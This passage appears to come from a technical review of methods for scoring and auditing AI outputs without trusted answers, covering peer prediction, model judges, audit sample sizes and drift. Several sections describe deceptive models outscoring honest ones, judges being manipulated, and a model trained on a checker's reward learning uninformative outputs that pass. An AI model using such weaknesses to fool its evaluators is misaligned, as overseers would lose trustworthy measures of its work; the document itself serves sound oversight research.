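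However, the critic's scores rose slightly under all four alterations, although in theory degrading a report cannot raise its score. One reason is that the critic only estimates the shared information. Some of the inserted tags also depended on the context, so they may have provided real but useless evidence that two texts belonged together.

The question about sources doesn't test whether a review is accurate, because a review that gets a paper's results wrong can still make it obvious which paper it is about. In the peer-review results, faithful AI reviews scored 0.901, reviews written under instructions to misstate a paper's results scored 0.893, and low-effort reviews scored 0.894. Real human reviews scored lower, at 0.818.

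### Scoring strong models with a weak one

Predicting one answer from another can be easier than judging whether either is right. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses this to evaluate models much more capable than the evaluator. A small "expert" model reads one participant's answer, and that participant's score is how much the answer raises the probability the expert assigns to another participant's answer.

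Their dataset has 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the correct answers only to check the results. In the training experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. These answers came from four participants, three honest and one instructed to deceive. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the grades of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

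In separate tests, peer prediction got better at distinguishing honest from deceptive answers as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror listening to an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone hardly needs the informant, so it matters little whether the informant's account is honest or misleading. A juror who understands less relies on the account more, so a misleading one does more damage to the juror's predictions.

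The pattern is less regular in their detailed results. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The 44% came from pairing a 3-billion-parameter expert with a 7-billion-parameter participant. Replacing that expert with one half its size raised the figure to 77%. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on tasks with known answers. This requires reference answers for at least a small sample, and it assumes that the best expert on those tasks will also be best on tasks without known answers.

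Detecting deception is also different from detecting errors. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. These figures are low because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. When Qiu and colleagues averaged by domain, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

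### Comparing the methods on the same texts

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They also tested a new version of the same-source critic, which splits the comparison text into separate statements and uses a model to check whether the candidate supports each one. The critic then subtracts the candidate's support for statements taken from an unrelated text, so that generic remarks add little to the score.

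The comparison correlated the scores with human ratings on four datasets. It also tested whether the scores behaved as they should when texts were altered: degradations, such as deleting every other sentence, should lower a score, while manipulations, such as rephrasing a text or making its claims more extreme, should not raise it.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
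|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source critic, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Critic, statement by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Four model judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

Model judges agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate. The whole-text critic's zero in the last column is limited evidence in its favor, because a measure that gave every text the same score would also pass all 30 tests. The statement-by-statement version is more convincing because it also detected most of the degradations.

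In all three degradations that it missed, a model wrote a plausible response from limited information, such as a news article's opening paragraph. This is close to the problem of valid but uninformative answers. The judges did worse on these responses. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these superficial answers considerably higher than the originals.

For five of the seven datasets, the comparison text was a trusted reference, so most of these results do not show how well the methods work without one. The manipulations were also fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues point out that if a score can be off by up to *ε* on average, a manipulation can raise its expected value by as much as 2*ε*. A model trained to maximise the score could search for texts on which the critic's error is especially large.

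### Sharing the wrong information

Even a perfect estimate of shared information would not show whether the information is useful. Suppose the two reviewers stop reading the papers and call a paper "good" if it has more than eight pages. If half the papers are that long, the reviewers agree every time and earn the maximum score of 1, compared with 0.36 for honest reviewing. Their reports carry one bit of information about length and perhaps none about quality.

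In text, the equivalent is to mention as many recognisable details of the source as possible. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that this could raise scores while making responses less useful, but they did not test whether it does. Their guarantee covers only changes a source makes to the information it already has. It does not cover adding irrelevant material that the other source is likely to share.

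GEM-S reduces this problem by discounting whatever the abstract already reveals, but someone has to choose what to discount. If it discounted everything in the paper, perfect estimates would give every review a score of zero, because the theory assumes that two reviews are independent given the paper and so share no further information.

A shared misconception scores as well as a shared insight, and models often make the same mistakes, as the experiments with independently written programs showed. Deliberate deception can succeed in a similar way. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues' basic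 proof assumes that the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. A second version relaxes this assumption if both groups are large and diverse, but neither version covers participants who coordinate their lies.

A source gets no credit for something that only it has noticed. If only one of two reviewers finds a fatal error in a proof, reporting the error does little to help predict the other's review.

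*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows that the information two sources share can understate what each knows about the task. The probabilities in the determinant example would arise if half the papers were good and each reviewer independently judged about 89% of all the papers correctly. Each verdict would then carry 0.49 bits about a paper's quality, but the two verdicts would share only 0.28 bits.

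Robertson replaces the second source with repeated runs of the same model. The procedure counts how many further runs it takes to get a matching answer, first on the same task and then on other tasks. If matches come much sooner on the same task, the answers carry a lot of information about it. On average, the estimate exactly equals the information that the answers retain about the task, although the number of runs has no upper limit. But misreading every task in a consistent way would not lower a model's score, and a model that just repeated the question would get the highest possible score.

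### Use outside formal domains

Peer prediction needs no formal language, specification or trusted answer, so it can work where a solver or theorem prover cannot. Unlike ratings of specificity, it also tends not to reward precise but invented details, because they are unlikely to help predict an independent report.

Most of the encouraging results for scoring without a trusted answer come from tasks in which both sources worked from the same document, so their outputs could share its content as well as their habits. Two models that answer an open research question have no such document, and much of what their answers share may come from similar training data.

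The scores are therefore best used to compare sources over many items, especially to detect low effort or missing content. They are weak evidence about any single answer. Even comparisons require a reason to believe that the sources worked independently and that what they share is relevant.

Scoring a text against a later observation may work better than scoring it against another opinion. Woodrow and Piech scored written summaries of what individual students understood by how well each summary predicted a program the student wrote afterwards. Summaries by experts reliably scored higher than generic ones. The summary writer's misconceptions about the student cannot affect the program unless the summary influenced the student. But an evaluator has to wait for the program, and the score reflects only the understanding that the program happens to reveal.

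## How many outputs people must audit

Peer prediction can rank sources, but a ranking does not show what share of a source's accepted outputs are uninformative. People can estimate that share by auditing a random sample of those outputs. Audits take time, so people need to know how many are enough.

### What a random sample establishes

Suppose auditors examine 60 randomly chosen outputs and find no uninformative ones. If 5% of all outputs were uninformative, this would happen only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so the auditors can put an upper bound of about 5% on the rate with 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 lowers the bound to about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3/*n* when auditors find none in *n* outputs. Finding one among the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

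Ruling out rare failures takes many audits because each tenfold cut in the bound requires ten times as many. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits with no failures. The person who inspected 284 surviving mutants for MutDafny in eight hours would need about 85 hours to inspect that many, and research proofs take far longer to read. A system that meets a 1% target can also fail the audit. If its true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain at least one uninformative output 78% of the time, and the auditors then cannot claim a rate below 1%.

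Common failures take few audits to find. In the Aletheia review, 50 of the 63 correct answers did not address the intended problem, so auditing three of those 63 at random would have found at least one such failure 99% of the time.

These bounds assume that auditors recognise every uninformative output. If they miss one in five, a bound of 1% should be 1.25%.

The bounds also depend on choosing the audited outputs at random, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the paper's multiple-choice questions correctly. If someone checked 200 of 8,000 such answers and found 161 right, they would know for certain only that the overall accuracy was between 2% and 99.5%, since the other 7,800 could all be wrong or all be right. Choosing the 200 at random makes such extremes very unlikely.

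Auditors can get a slightly more accurate estimate than a simple random sample gives by grouping outputs, for instance by the model's stated confidence, and sampling at random within each group. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the groups differ in how often they contain errors. In simulated audits of 200 GPT-5.5 answers, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more audits. A simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points. Giving every group the same number of audits was worse than not grouping, with a typical error of 4.6 points.

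Another approach is to have people audit the cases that look most doubtful, as Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) do in *AURA* for a model judge's comparisons of two answers. This may find more mistakes per audit, but the failure rate among these cases does not estimate the overall rate because they were not chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a supposedly trustworthy starting set can inherit the bias of the judge that helped select it.

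### Correcting a model judge's verdicts

A model judge can check thousands of outputs that people don't have time to check. Its verdicts contain errors, but people can audit some of the same outputs to measure how often it is wrong and correct for that.

Suppose people audit 140 random outputs and find 20 uninformative ones. The judge flags 16 of those 20, so its *detection rate* is 80%. It also flags 12 of the 120 informative outputs, a *false-alarm rate* of 10%. It then flags 20% of another 10,000 outputs. If the true rate is *r*, the flagged share should be

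0.8*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) = 0.2

which gives *r* = 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction applies to the total, not to individual verdicts. About 857 of the 2,000 flagged outputs would be false alarms, and the judge would have missed about 286 other outputs that are uninformative. Nobody can tell which verdicts are wrong without further audits.

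The 14% is also uncertain, because the detection rate comes from only 20 cases. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the limit is 20%, the judge would flag 24% of outputs from a system exactly at the limit (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), so a test that ignored the uncertainty would approve a system with 20% flagged. The paper's test subtracts a safety margin that grows as the number of audits shrinks. With 140 audits and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a bad system, the margin is 4.7 points, so a system passes only if the judge flags at most 19.3% of its outputs. The system with 20% flagged narrowly fails, although its true failure rate is probably well below 20%.

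Feng and colleagues' theorem on this control of wrong approvals has an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow, although they describe the control as holding for finite samples. They acknowledge that the approximation may break down when failures are rare. They also advise choosing the judge on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the audited cases makes wrong approvals more likely.

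### When a judge saves audits

*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, uses the same data differently. It starts with the share of all outputs that the judge flags, then adds the human flag rate minus the judge's flag rate in the audited sample. If the judge flagged 20% of all outputs and 28 of the 140 in the sample, while people flagged 20 of those 140, the estimate is 20% − 5.7% = 14.3%. A refined version gives the judge less weight if it is less reliable.

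Every method gives 14.3% in this example, and so does simply dividing 20 by 140. They differ in precision:

| Method | Typical sampling error with 140 audits |
|---|---|
| Human audits alone | 3.0 points |
| Correction by detection and false-alarm rates | 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight on the judge | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2.3 points |

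So correcting the judge's verdicts for its error rates gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge, even with 10,000 extra verdicts. The correction uses the audits only to measure the judge and leaves out the most direct evidence, that people found 20 of the 140 audited outputs uninformative. Prediction-powered inference keeps that evidence, and with the best weight on the judge's verdicts, 140 audits give about as precise an estimate as 220 would without a judge. That weight is hard to estimate from few audits, though.

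In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, Feng and colleagues likewise found that prediction-powered inference usually detected acceptable systems more often than their own test. They accept their test's lower detection rate because it provides separate error rates, which help people choose or improve a judge.

They also prove when their test beats human audits alone. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and a true rate *r* close to the limit, the condition for large samples is

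(*d* − *f*)² × *r*(1 − *r*) > *r* × *d*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*) × *f*(1 − *f*)

In the example, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.10. False alarms contribute most of the right side because six in seven outputs are informative. With detection still at 80%, the judge would start to save audits once its false-alarm rate fell below about 5.5%. The judge in *Verus-SpecGym* missed 26% of wrong specifications and rejected 8% of good ones. At the same true rate, it would have to halve its false alarms to save audits.

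Choi and colleagues tested how often real judges meet such a condition. Eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 judge-model pairs on each of two benchmarks. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how many human labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct auditing. GPT-5.5 usually answered correctly, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 81% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time when judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and this pairing gave the largest saving, needing about 31% fewer labels. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 approved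 40% of wrong answers.

Running a judge also costs money, so Choi and colleagues calculated how expensive a human label must be before each judge saves money. At October 2026 model prices, the break-even points for the six useful pairs were $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. All six are worth using if an expert's audit costs more than $21.55, but the other 50 pairs aren't worth using at any audit price.

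These results apply to correction by error rates, and prediction-powered inference could make more of the same judges useful. But the results are too favourable in that they leave out the auditing needed to find enough wrong answers to measure the judge on. When failures are rare, this is most of the auditing. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to audit about 2,000 random outputs to find 20 uninformative ones, and that audit alone would give the rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point. They could plant known failures instead, but a judge may find planted failures easier to catch than natural ones.

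### What evaluators can learn without labels

Both kinds of correction need some human verdicts. Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that no evaluator can do without them. Wang's theorem concerns *calibration*, which is whether a model that states 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

The proof compares two possible worlds:

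1. In the first, the model's accuracy always equals its stated confidence, so the calibration error is 0.
2. In the second, the model gives the same answers to the same questions with the same confidence, but the gap is always 100 points, so the error is 1.
3. An evaluator without correct answers observes exactly the same things in both worlds, so it returns the same estimate.
4. No number is less than 0.5 away from both 0 and 1, so the estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of the worlds.

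Asking more questions does not help, because the additional observations are also the same in both worlds.

The figure of 0.5 applies only if the model states a confidence of 0% or 100%, because otherwise the gap can't reach 100 points. If the model always states 90%, the largest possible gap is 90 points, which occurs when every answer is wrong. The argument still works, but the unavoidable worst-case error falls to 45 points.

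A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires both worlds to be possible. If a model answers that 7 × 8 = 54, it is wrong in every possible world, and a judge that can multiply will know this without an answer key. Wang applies the theorem to model judges "regardless of" their capability, which seems too strong to me. The judges that Choi and colleagues tested were not shown the correct answers but could often tell right answers from wrong ones, though they could not establish how often they were right without labels.

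Wang's experiments add little support on this point. Wang tests whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap, and reports that most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But some of the correlations have values that are possible only with three data points, so few that almost any relationship would go undetected.

Evaluators can detect some uninformative outputs without labels, because the two-worlds argument fails when the text alone determines whether an output is informative. For example, a verifier can prove that a postcondition of "true" is vacuous in every world. Similarly, if two programs return different outputs for the same input, they do so regardless of what anyone intended.

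The argument does apply to what the user meant. Someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates may want it to keep one copy of each number or to drop every repeated number. The request and the specification read the same either way, so an evaluator that sees only the text must give the same verdict in both cases. If every request were this ambiguous, an estimate of the share of outputs that matched users' intent could be off by 50 percentage points or more. Most requests are less ambiguous, and context often makes one reading much more likely, so the usual error should be smaller.

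### Auditors who disagree

The calculations so far have treated human verdicts as correct. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree when there is no right answer. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. The headline improvement, to 68%, applies only to post-discussion preferences about which the researcher was strongly confident, and these made up less than a fifth of the total.

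The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Baig and colleagues classified the disagreements using transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, which a second look can fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would not settle these last two kinds of disagreement. The time limit may also have mattered. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion took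 only about 10 minutes per proposal.

Model judges did worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released after Fable 5 and were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance here.

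Part of the problem was that the models often judged proposals by how well they answered their motivating questions, although both the models and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about one in four right on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

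Disagreement between auditors is most damaging when failures are rare. Suppose two auditors agree 77% of the time because each independently misjudges 13% of outputs. If 1% of outputs are uninformative, each auditor will flag about 14%, and nearly all of those will be false alarms. Auditing more outputs would make the 14% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

Narrower questions can reduce these errors. Auditors may disagree about whether a specification is "strong enough", but they can easily check whether it wrongly accepts 100 as the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. If auditors must support each negative verdict with such an example, false alarms should become much rarer, though this is seldom possible for research proposals.

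### Why an audit ages

An audit covers the outputs of one model, on one set of tasks, with one checker. Its results can go out of date because further training changes the outputs, and if the checker supplies the reward, training favours whatever the checker accepts. In the *Re:Form* experiments, the share of accepted specifications that were provably at least as strong as the ground truth fell from 54% to 40% after the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the verifier's reward alone.

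A judge's error rates also go out of date when the model changes, because people measured them on the old model's mistakes. Suppose the judge from the earlier example flags 12% of the new model's outputs instead of 20%. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate falls from 14% to 3%. But if the new model has learned to write uninformative outputs that look substantial, the judge's detection rate might have dropped from 80% to 20%. The true rate would then be 20%, so the outputs would have got worse even though the estimate fell. Using the judge's verdicts as a training reward makes such a drop in detection more likely.

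Wang proposes calculating how long a calibration audit stays valid by dividing the tolerable change in error by the rate of drift. If a change of 2 points is acceptable and the error drifts by half a point a month, the audit lasts four months. The formula assumes steady drift, but a training run can change a model's behaviour within days, so a new version needs a new audit even if the last one was recent.

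The new audit can be small if the aim is only to catch a large deterioration. In the example, 60 new audits would find about 12 uninformative outputs if the true rate were 20%, and about 2 if it were 3%. Confirming that a rate of 1% has stayed at 1% would again take hundreds of audits for every version.
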